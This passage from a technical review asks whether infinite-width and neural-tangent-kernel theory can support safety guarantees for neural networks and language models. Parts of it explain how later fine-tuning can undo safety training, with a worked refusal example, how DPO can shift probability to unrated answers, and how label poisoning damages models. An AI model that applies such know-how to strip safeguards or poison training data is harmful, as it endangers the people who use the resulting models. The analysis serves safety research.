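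The first condition held at moderate widths, from about 500 units in the fully connected networks. The second failed in every network tested, including a two-layer network with up to 10 million units and only 16 training points. For a WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured instability was many orders of magnitude above the permitted value, and it increased with more data. The theoretical bound on the change in the derivatives is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the width, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many units. The conditions are sufficient for fast convergence but may not be necessary, so the failure that Wenger and colleagues measured removes the guarantee of speed without showing that the optimiser is slow.

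The kernel limit also predicts that very wide networks should forget less when they learn a series of tasks, because their weights hardly move. This held for two-layer networks on rotated digits. In WideResNets, it depended on how long the networks trained on each task. After a few epochs per task, wider networks forgot less, mainly because they had learned less. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to high accuracy on every task, forgetting no longer fell with width, and the weights still moved a long way. This is compatible with *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), which found that extra width helps only when it reduces feature learning. A developer who wants a model to retain earlier training through later updates therefore can't rely on width alone.

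### Uncertainty estimates

Many safety arguments need a model to recognise when it is unsure, so that it can refuse, ask a person or fall back on a cautious default. The kernel limit appears to offer exactly this. If one treats the NTK as the covariance of a Gaussian process, the variance of the prediction at a new input x is

K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

In the earlier example, two training inputs have a kernel value of 0.5 with each other, and a new input has kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 with them. If each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the variance at the new input is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.55. A new input with kernel values of zero with both training inputs would have a standard deviation of 1. A system that refers a case to a person whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.4 would refer both new inputs.

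The training labels don't appear in this formula. In the limit, uncertainty depends only on how similar the new input is to the training inputs, and the architecture fixes the measure of similarity. A network that learns features learns from the labels which differences between inputs matter. It may learn to ignore a difference that was irrelevant in training, and then be confidently wrong about an input where that difference determines the correct answer.

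Wenger and colleagues tested kernel-based uncertainty in contextual bandits, a type of problem in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and observes only the reward of that action. The program picks the action with the highest value of

predicted reward + γ × standard deviation

so it sometimes tries actions just because it knows little about them. The number γ controls how often. Suppose action A has a predicted reward of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and action B has 0.2 with 0.1. With γ = 1 the program picks A, and with γ = 100 it picks B.

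The NeuralUCB algorithm uses kernel theory to set γ, which controls how much it explores. With this choice, it provably performs near-optimally if the network is wide enough. In the tests, however, γ quickly became so large that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore. It often did no better than choosing at random, and raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. The original NeuralUCB experiments had used a constant γ.

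The problem here was mainly the scale of the uncertainty. The same kind of kernel-based standard deviation worked well with a constant γ of 0.01, and almost as well when a statistical method learned the scale from the data. The loose bounds that make the proved widths so large probably also affect the theoretical γ, so the bandit results alone don't prove that the kernel ranks inputs badly by uncertainty. But the guarantee depended on the theoretical γ, so a developer who replaces it with a tuned value has a method that worked on past data, with no proof that it will work on unfamiliar cases. In the referral system above, halving the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.28 would let the first case through without review.

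Wenger and colleagues also compared a finite network directly with its infinite limit. The finite network had three layers, a width of 128 and about 50,000 parameters, a common choice for regression on real data. Its predictions and uncertainty differed greatly from those of the limit, and making it ten times wider did not reduce the differences much. All of these results concern the kernel limit, and Wenger and colleagues did not test muP.

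Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) report more favourable evidence in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained groups of 150 small networks, with only 30 units per hidden layer, that differed in their random initial weights. The tasks were MNIST, CIFAR and measuring particle energies. For each group, they divided the standard deviation of the test loss by its mean. This ratio was of the same order of magnitude as at infinite width, and at both widths it stopped depending on the amount of training data once there was enough. But the test loss is an average over 10,000 inputs, so the ratio could be right even if the limit overstated the uncertainty on half of the inputs and understated it on the other half. A referral system needs the right value for each case.

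The spread between trained networks is also a different quantity from the Gaussian-process variance above. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that, even at infinite width, the uncertainty due to random initial weights differs from Bayesian uncertainty, which reflects how many explanations fit the data. Anyone who uses an uncertainty estimate from the limit in a safety argument has to specify which kind it is.

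*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) reports that explicit bounds on the gap between trained finite networks and their Gaussian limit remain scarce, and gives such bounds for networks with a single hidden layer. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) instead computes uncertainty from the finite network's own kernel. This method doesn't require the network to be near infinite width, but the limit's theorems no longer apply, so developers have to test whether the estimates are reliable on the kinds of input they care about.

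## Experiments on whether feature-learning networks converge as they widen

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that widening an image classifier eventually made it slightly worse, because its error moved towards that of the kernel predictor. Under muP, training changes the features at any width, so a network of ordinary size could plausibly be close to its infinite-width limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) by training the same architectures at many widths.

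Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so the experiments used the widest trained network as a stand-in for the limit. If networks converge as they widen, the difference between one width and the next should shrink, and the networks should get closer to the widest one. The learning rate was the same at every width, since one form of the muP rules keeps it fixed as width grows. Most of the training was "online", meaning examples rarely or never repeated, so the networks could not just memorise them.

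| Task | Network | Length of training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-5m (five million small images) | ResNet-18 | One pass | 128 channels |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with randomly altered images | About 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 units |

These are practical widths. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

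Networks with equal losses can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also tracked the score each network gave the correct answer on individual test images and hidden words. These scores settled as width grew, and the root-mean-square gap to the widest network shrank steadily on all three tasks. This evidence is much closer to what a limit argument requires than matching accuracy is, but the gap is still an average, and the language comparison used only 100 test points.

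The networks' internals converged too. Before training, the signals arriving at a layer's units follow a bell curve. Training on CIFAR-5m gave them a clearly different distribution, which was nearly the same at every large width. The similarities between the representations of different images also agreed across widths, as did the attention patterns of wide transformers. On CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues matched networks under the kernel rule and muP at a width of 128 and then widened them. The wider networks trained more slowly under the kernel rule, but under muP they trained slightly faster and approached their limit sooner.

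### Agreement weakens as training goes on

On CIFAR-5m, the agreement lasted for the whole run. On ImageNet and in language modelling, all but the narrowest networks started on the same loss curve, and then the narrower ones fell behind in order of increasing width. The width needed to imitate the limit therefore depends on both the task and the length of training.

Late in training, the losses on the two harder tasks closely followed the formula

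loss = C p^(−β) + D

where p is the width and D is the loss that the formula predicts at infinite width. The good fit is evidence that a limit exists, since differences between successive widths could also shrink without the loss ever settling. But the exponent β varied with the task and was far from 1, the value that finite-width corrections to the mean-field limit predict. The difference matters for anyone who wants to extrapolate. With β = 1, cutting the remaining gap to a tenth takes ten times the width, whereas an exponent of 0.5, say, would require a hundred times. The standard correction series would give the wrong answer for these networks.

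Vyas and colleagues limit their conclusion to widening with the training time held fixed. But Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that language model developers usually increase the data along with the number of parameters, and that the number of training steps is large compared with the width. At fixed depth, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters, and with a fixed number of tokens per parameter it also quadruples the training data. A wider model stays near the limit for longer but also trains for longer, and the 2023 experiments do not settle which effect is larger. A larger model is therefore not necessarily closer to its limit when training ends.

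### Why averaging narrow networks does not give a wide one

A finite network's output differs from the infinite-width limit in two ways. First, it varies with the random initial weights. Vyas and colleagues found that this variance is inversely proportional to width. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different seeds removes it. Second, the averaged output still differs from the output of the infinitely wide network, and this difference is the finite-width bias.

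Suppose the right output for some input is 1 and a very wide network gives 0.9. Narrow networks give 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds. The expected squared error of a single narrow network is 0.09 from the bias plus 0.04 from the variance, or 0.13. Averaging the outputs of ten narrow networks reduces the variance to 0.004 and the total to 0.094. Averaging a million removes nearly all the variance but leaves the 0.09 from the bias, which is nine times the wide network's error of 0.01.

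In the experiments, a single wide network likewise beat large ensembles of narrow ones. At narrow widths the bias was much larger than the variance, and the bias was larger on harder tasks.

To find a cause, Vyas and colleagues studied small networks in the kernel regime, where the learning speed of each pattern depends on an eigenvalue of the kernel. The eigenvalues of the average kernel hardly changed with width, but a larger share of the task fell on slow patterns in narrow networks. For example, suppose the fast pattern has an eigenvalue of 1 and the slow one 0.1. If a tenth of the task lies on the slow pattern, the squared error after 5 units of time is about 4% of its initial value, and if a fifth does, it is about 7%. Averaging does not help because all the seeds share the extra weight on slow patterns. The kernels of the trained CIFAR-5m networks differed in the same way, though the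 wide networks had only a slight advantage.

Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't establish that networks are close to the limit. Differences between seeds measure only the variance, so ten narrow networks can produce similar outputs that all differ from the limit by the same amount.

Training repeatedly on the same data weakened the convergence further. When Vyas and colleagues made many passes over 200,000 images, the tiny remaining training errors still differed between widths at the largest sizes they could try, although performance on test images converged. With 50,000 training images, half of them mislabeled, large differences between widths remained even on test images, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

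### What the transfer of learning rates shows

muP is most widely used for hyperparameter transfer, which means choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, on a small network and reusing them on a larger one. This works because, under muP, the best learning rate for a small network is often close to the best one for a much larger network. *σTransfer* (2026) describes the standard example, in which Greg Yang and others tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

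The larger model computes a better function than the small one, which is why a developer trains it. Transfer can therefore succeed between models whose functions differ, so its success does not show that both models are near the same limit.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, distinguish precisely between convergence of the best learning rate and convergence of the network. Near the best learning rate the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so the extra loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. If an error of 0.1 in the logarithm of the learning rate raises the loss by 0.01, an error of 0.01 raises it by only 0.0001. A small model may therefore have a loss far above that of the limit and still supply a nearly ideal learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer "fast" when the extra loss from using the small model's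 learning rate shrinks faster than the loss gap between that model and the limit. They prove that when transfer is fast, tuning the small model and reusing its learning rate makes better use of computing power than tuning the large model directly.

Their explanation is that training has a part that hardly depends on width and a part that improves with it. At each layer, they picked out the few directions of movement that reduced the loss most. In transformers trained under muP, these directions produced most of the fall in loss and reduced it by nearly the same amount at every width, so they largely determined the best learning rate. The gains from extra width came from the many remaining directions. When they split the loss by example, the stable part corresponded to easy examples and the width-dependent part to hard ones in the tail of the data. This is bad for safety arguments, because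 a guarantee would be most useful on unusual and difficult inputs.

Learning-rate transfer does not always work under muP either. On one synthetic task, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192, so the best rate for narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones. Mathematicians have only partly explained the cases that do work. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Hayou proved in 2025 that the best learning rate of a linear network under muP converges to a nonzero value, but this does not establish that it converges quickly. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes the link between transfer and feature learning in the limit as a conjecture, and *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls the idea behind it a heuristic without guarantees.

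For transformers trained with AdamW, muP differs from standard practice in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations. Almost all the benefit came from one difference, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector. Standard practice lowers this rate as the model widens, which slows the layer's learning and makes training unstable. Correcting it gave transfer about as good as full muP. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence of which scaling rule a model follows, and even weaker evidence of how close the model is to that rule's limit.

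### Where width theory predicts practice

In *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks*, Haas (2025) is more optimistic about the theory, provided it includes every relevant part of training. One of the three studies in this doctoral thesis starts from a failed prediction about networks trained the way most practitioners train them, with one learning rate for all layers, retuned at each size. Infinite-width theory predicted that large learning rates would make these networks unstable, and that rates small enough for stability would stop feature learning as width grew. But the best learning rates fall much more slowly with width than the theory requires for stability, and the networks still learn features.

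Haas traces the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, the training signal is the difference between output and label, so a large output causes a large correction, which can overshoot and produce an even larger output. Classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy instead, which first converts the outputs into probabilities. The training signal is then the difference between a probability and a label of 0 or 1, which never exceeds 1 in size, however large the outputs become. Hidden layers can therefore keep learning stably while the outputs grow without bound as the width increases. Experiments at moderate widths confirmed the corrected predictions.

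This changes which limit is relevant to many existing models. Yang and Hu's result that PyTorch's default settings lead to a kernel limit assumes that the learning rate shrinks fast enough with width to keep the output finite. With cross-entropy, practitioners can choose larger rates and end up in a different limit, where the network learns features but its output scores do not stay finite. A premise that such a model is close to its limit would have to concern something that does converge, such as the hidden features, rather than the scores.

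Other components also need their own analysis. Haas considered sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, to find solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. Under ordinary muP, this shift has a real effect only on the last layer of a very wide network. Scaling the shift separately in each layer restores the intended effect and lets both the learning rate and the size of the shift transfer across widths.

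*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (Liu and Gu, 2026) derives new scaling rules for a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The weights that control how fast the network's memory fades need a learning rate proportional to one over the square root of the width, which standard muP does not prescribe. In experiments, learning rates transferred under the new rules but not under standard practice. The paper also cites earlier work showing that plain muP fails to produce feature learning in Mamba, a state-space model. So a developer cannot assume that a new architecture has the muP limit just because the training code applies the muP rules.

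### One neuron or many for each role

In the mean-field limit, neurons behave like independent draws from a smooth distribution, so a finite layer approximates the limit only if it has many neurons in each role.

If one neuron in 500 has a certain role, a layer of 50,000 neurons contains about 100 of them, and this number would vary by about 10% if the neurons were independent draws. If only one in 50,000 has the role, such a layer would contain one on average, but about 37% of layers would have none and about 26% would have two or more. The average over infinitely many neurons therefore describes any one of these layers poorly. Training might fill every rare role exactly once, but then the neurons would not be independent draws.

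Nick Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in language models are understandable on their own. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found one main job in roughly 90% of cases and two related jobs in about 7%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

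These numbers do not contradict mean-field theory. Even if each neuron has only one function, many neurons could share that function. A layer with a thousand identical neurons for each function would be consistent with both the essay and the theory.

Another observation in the essay is harder to reconcile with the simplest mean-field picture. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons covered specific kinds. If a narrow layer were a random sample of the infinite one, it would contain a few of the specialised neurons and lack the rest. The broader neurons in the small versions fit the finding of Vyas and colleagues that narrow networks are biased as well as noisy. If the number of roles grew in proportion to width, the number of neurons per role would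 stay the same, and widening would not bring the network closer to the mean-field limit.

Such splitting may stop once a network has a neuron for every distinction that helps with its task. Extra neurons would then duplicate existing roles, and the theory would start to apply. That could explain why a ten-class image task needed only 128 channels while language needed thousands of units, although none of these studies counted roles in both kinds of network.

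Evidence on how many neurons share a role in language models is indirect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for different concepts related to the fact. Mean-field theory needs a stricter kind of redundancy, in which neurons are interchangeable and losing one in a hundred weakens a signal by about 1%. A group of neurons with different contributions can also keep working after losing one, but averaging over the group would erase the differences between them.

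Measurements across model sizes leave the same question open. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

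The larger number could mean more copies of each role or more roles. The falling share suggests that the distribution of roles is still changing with size, since the share should be roughly constant near a mean-field limit. This evidence is weak, though, because models in such a family differ in more than width. A cleaner test would be to train networks of several widths under muP on the same data, with several seeds per width, and count the neurons in each role. Near the limit, these counts should grow in proportion to width, even for roles that matter only on rare inputs.

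## Whether fine-tuning of language models is close to linear

Much of the safety training of language models is fine-tuning. After pretraining a model on a huge amount of text, a developer trains it further on a far smaller set of examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests or pairs of answers that people have ranked. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so it could be close to linear even though training from scratch usually is not. If it is, developers could use the kernel formulas to calculate what safety training does.

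### The expansion around pretrained weights

Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and θ the weights after fine-tuning. The linear approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The output f(x) could be the log-odds that the model refuses request x. If the approximation holds throughout training with squared loss, the fine-tuned model's output is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

This is the prediction formula of the kernel limit, except that f₀ is the pretrained model's output and the kernel is the empirical NTK, computed from the pretrained network's gradients.

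Unlike the infinite-width NTK, this kernel depends on what the network learned in pretraining. A model can therefore fine-tune almost linearly and still be far from the infinite-width limit of a randomly initialised network. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining gives no benefit in that limit, so useful pretraining is evidence that a network is not in it. The closeness premise for fine-tuning must be that the model stays near its own linear approximation, which theorems about wide random networks do not establish.

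There is still good reason to expect some linearity in fine-tuning. In the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, κ = EH/G², E is the error at the start of training. A pretrained model that already nearly solves a task starts with a small E, which lowers κ, so its slopes hardly change before it fits the data.

### Where linearisation worked and where it failed

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) turned this intuition into a theorem. It assumes that the pretrained model's error signal on every example of the new task vanishes as the model gets wider. Under some technical conditions, fine-tuning then becomes linear in the limit. The assumption fits safety training poorly, because safety training often has to change behaviour that the model learned in pretraining. For example, a model that readily answers a dangerous request starts with a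 large error relative to the refusal its developers want.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. Malladi and colleagues turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For a film review, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They trained on 16 or 64 examples per label and repeated each experiment with five random training sets.

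A task counted as linear if the kernel predictor reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the linearised model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the relative change in the kernel stayed below 2. The kernel predictor consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight tasks consistently met all three criteria. The table shows accuracies for five tasks with 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent.

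| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, on more varied text (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |

Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt, for example, was little more than a colon, which gives the model almost no hint of the task. Prompts clearly matter, because when they attached a new classifier to the model instead of using a prompt, the kernel predictor fell up to 16 points behind on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. But on SNLI the gap also grew with more data, from 7.9 points at 16 examples per label to 11.8 at 64, and safety training usually involves far more examples than that.

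The tests are also lenient. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. If fine-tuning raises the refusal rate on dangerous requests from 20% to 98%, a linearised model that refuses only 59% of them would pass, because it achieves half the improvement.

The learning rate can break linearity, as on AG News, where the kernel predictor solved the task but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have sufficed, but their search for the best performance selected a larger one. Developers who tune for performance could leave the linear regime in the same way without noticing. The theory for Adam also covers only early training, when the optimiser behaves as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry.

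Later evidence suggests that the kernel's scale changes more than its structure. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's NTK changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar pattern in wide convolutional networks. Rescaling the kernel in this way does not change the final predictions.

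### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning near linear

Developers can also push a model towards linear behaviour. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. For squared loss and gradient flow, they prove that after training time t

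‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 G E (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where G limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights and E is the pretrained model's error. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the bound never exceeds 2GE/λ.

Their bound on the gap between the network's outputs and those of the linear model is weaker. It grows as t² without the penalty and in proportion to t with it. It covers only the fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't limit the gap on any other request.

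The experiments used RoBERTa-base with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The two tasks were SST-2 and CoLA (classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical).

| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight movement | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight movement | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
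| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 barely reduced accuracy, but it didn't make the models linear. On SST-2, it cut the weight movement by 87% but the output gap by only 17%, and a penalty of 1 made the gap larger than no penalty did. Even with a penalty of 10, the two models' predicted probabilities on SST-2 still differed by a KL divergence of 0.43. That is the divergence if, for example, one model gives a label a probability of 99% and the other gives it 62%.

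The error of a linear approximation at given weights shrinks with the square of their distance from the starting weights. Moving 7.5 times less should therefore have cut the error about 56-fold, so most of the remaining gap between the network and the linear model probably has another source. In the proof, the linear model trains without the penalty. If the experiments did the same, a strong penalty would constrain the network but not the linear model, and the two would differ even if the linear approximation were exact.

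Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say their analysis of linearity applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They also tested two small text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, but for these they compared properties of the kernel with accuracy and did not measure the gap. The penalty also has a drawback for safety training, because it pulls the model back towards the behaviour developers want to change.

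Small weight changes don't guarantee linearity, since the slopes may change quickly. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, derive a fine-tuning method from the linear approximation, but they warn that even small differences in a language model's weights can cause large differences in loss.

### Predicting side effects one step at a time

A weaker kind of linearity is enough to predict the effect of a single update. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. For one step on prompt x with answer y, the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ change by

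Δ log π(· | x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y) + a remainder of order η²

In this formula, G is the error signal (the predicted probabilities minus the target), K is the kernel at the current weights, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. The analysis uses a new kernel at every step, so the kernel doesn't have to stay constant during training. Any smooth network satisfies the formula if the step is small enough.

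Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, and the training raises the log-odds of refusal by 2. If that request has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.7 with a question about making bath bombs, the log-odds of refusing the harmless question rise by 1.4, which raises a 10% refusal rate to 31%. For a poem request with a kernel value of 0.05, the refusal rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study such over-refusal.

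Ren and Sutherland use the same reasoning to offer a hypothetical explanation of hallucination. Training on the answer to question B can make the model more likely to use phrases or facts from that answer when responding to question A.

Their best-known result is about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Others had observed that running DPO for too long made even the preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. A step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer raises the raw score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer gains the most. The table gives an invented example with four possible answers and one step of size 1.

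| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's current favourite | 80% | 89.3% |
| Preferred by the human rater | 10% | 5.5% |
| Another answer | 9% | 4.9% |
| Rejected by the human rater | 1% | 0.2% |

The preferred answer loses almost half its probability, although the step was meant to lower only the rejected one. The example leaves out that DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. In a real model the two pushes act through different kernel values, so they don't necessarily cancel. If the preferred answer is a careful refusal and the rejected one is harmful, a third answer that nobody rated may gain the most probability.

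The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds in models that process both images and text. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to curvature. Ordinary training shrinks errors, but training away from an answer makes them grow, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. This growth could also move the model out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

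Developers can use these predictions before they commit to an update. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and defines an influence score for each token, which can identify harmful tokens before the model trains on them. A developer could also compute the kernel between a planned safety example and each prompt on a list of sensitive prompts, then inspect the prompts with the largest values. But this covers only the listed prompts. To show that an update doesn't make the model more likely to comply with any dangerous request, the developer would need a bound over all possible prompts.

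### Straight lines in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from a reward for each one. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses the empirical NTK to explain why this training tends to make models more confident and their answers less varied. Part of the kernel is the inner product of the model's internal features at two inputs. These features are similar across different samples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction.

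Because of this part of the kernel, rewarding a token in one context also raises its probability in others. The model samples mostly tokens that already have high probability, so rewards tend to raise those probabilities further. Tomihari drops the second-order term because learning rates are usually small and optimisers limit the size of gradients, but does not measure the term's size.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, measured a different kind of linearity by fitting a straight line to each weight's value over training. They studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the typical R², the share of a weight's variation that the line explains, was above 0.7. The log-probabilities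 of fixed pieces of text were about as linear. For supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, the median R² of the weights was only 0.43.

These lines are fitted against training time, whereas the kernel formulas apply only when outputs are linear in the weights. A model that is linear in its weights approaches its target along an exponential curve, fast at first and then more slowly, so the lower R² for supervised fine-tuning doesn't show that it is further from the kernel regime.

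However, if both the weights and the outputs move in straight lines, the outputs must be roughly linear in the weights along that path. Wang and colleagues also found that second-order effects contributed little to the change in a representative layer's output. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The test texts were reasoning traces that the original model had generated, so they are unlikely to include the rare requests that matter most for safety.

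Weights followed nearly straight paths even when the updates were larger. The average R² was also above 0.7 for weights that changed by more than 5%, and for weights in a run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of the typical 10⁻⁶. That run was less stable, and its accuracy on a maths competition test dropped by roughly 30%, so a model can deteriorate while its weights follow nearly straight lines.

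Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths mainly to noisy rewards, which average out everything except the most common successful patterns. Adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58. Their mathematical explanation assumes the kernel regime, and its error bound grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

The linear approximation worked only over a limited range. When the researchers extended the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300, performance on the maths test peaked at a predicted step 900 and then fell. Extrapolating that far triples any error in the estimated movement. Extrapolation worked better when the researchers regularly returned to real training. One schedule alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones and needed only 180 real steps to match a model trained for 1,100.

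Extrapolating the outputs gave scores on average 4.2% higher than continued training did, because it avoided the actual model's late decline. The real outputs must therefore have stopped changing linearly late in training. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tomihari measured the error of the linear approximation when training a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Later fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a model again after its safety training. In the linear regime, the effects of the two rounds simply add up. If safety training moves the weights by Δ and later training moves them by Δ′, the output is

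f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · Δ + ∇f₀(x) · Δ′

where ∇f₀(x) is the gradient at the pretrained weights. The last term can cancel the one before it. Suppose safety training raises the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request by 3. A company then trains the model to comply with a harmless instruction, which lowers the log-odds of refusal there by 10. If the instruction has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.3 with the dangerous request, refusal of the dangerous request falls by 3, and the effect of the safety training is gone.

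The original developer could predict this only by knowing the later training data, which they can't know for a model whose weights anyone can download. Small updates are also easy to reverse, because if a small movement Δ was enough to create the safe behaviour, the equally small movement −Δ removes it.

Two updates that are each nearly linear may not be when combined, because the second-order error grows with the square of the total change in the weights. Two equal steps in the same direction produce four times the error of one. How much change a model tolerates may also depend on its pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes weights more sensitive to changes of any kind, including fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than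 one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Developers therefore can't assume that a change in weights will be harmless just because it was harmless in a version of the model with less pretraining.

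## Robustness certificates computed from the infinite-width limit

The kernel formulas express a trained model's predictions in terms of its training labels, so an analyst can use them to calculate the most damage an attacker could do by changing some of those labels (label poisoning, or label flipping). *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which a single flipped label cut a network's accuracy by over 17%, and another showing that $60 would have been enough to poison several web-scale datasets.

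The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number r such that no attacker can change the prediction by altering r or fewer labels before training. A certificate is exact if it gives this radius, and incomplete if it gives only a lower bound.

### Replacing the network with a kernel machine

Sabanayagam and colleagues call their method LabelCert. It relies on an equivalence between infinitely wide networks and support vector machines (SVMs), a classical type of classifier. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and a network trains with the soft-margin loss, which penalises every training example whose score is not at least 1 on the correct side of zero. In the kernel limit, the network's score for a test input t is then

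score(t) = Σ_i α_i y_i K(t, x_i)

where K is the NTK, y_i is the label of training input x_i, and the prediction is the sign of the score. The weights α_i lie between 0 and a constant C, which caps the influence of any one example.

Training sets the weights α_i, which depend on all the labels. Flipping one label changes that label's sign in the sum and usually changes the other weights too. Finding the worst attack is therefore a nested optimization problem, because the attacker must account for how training responds to each choice of labels.

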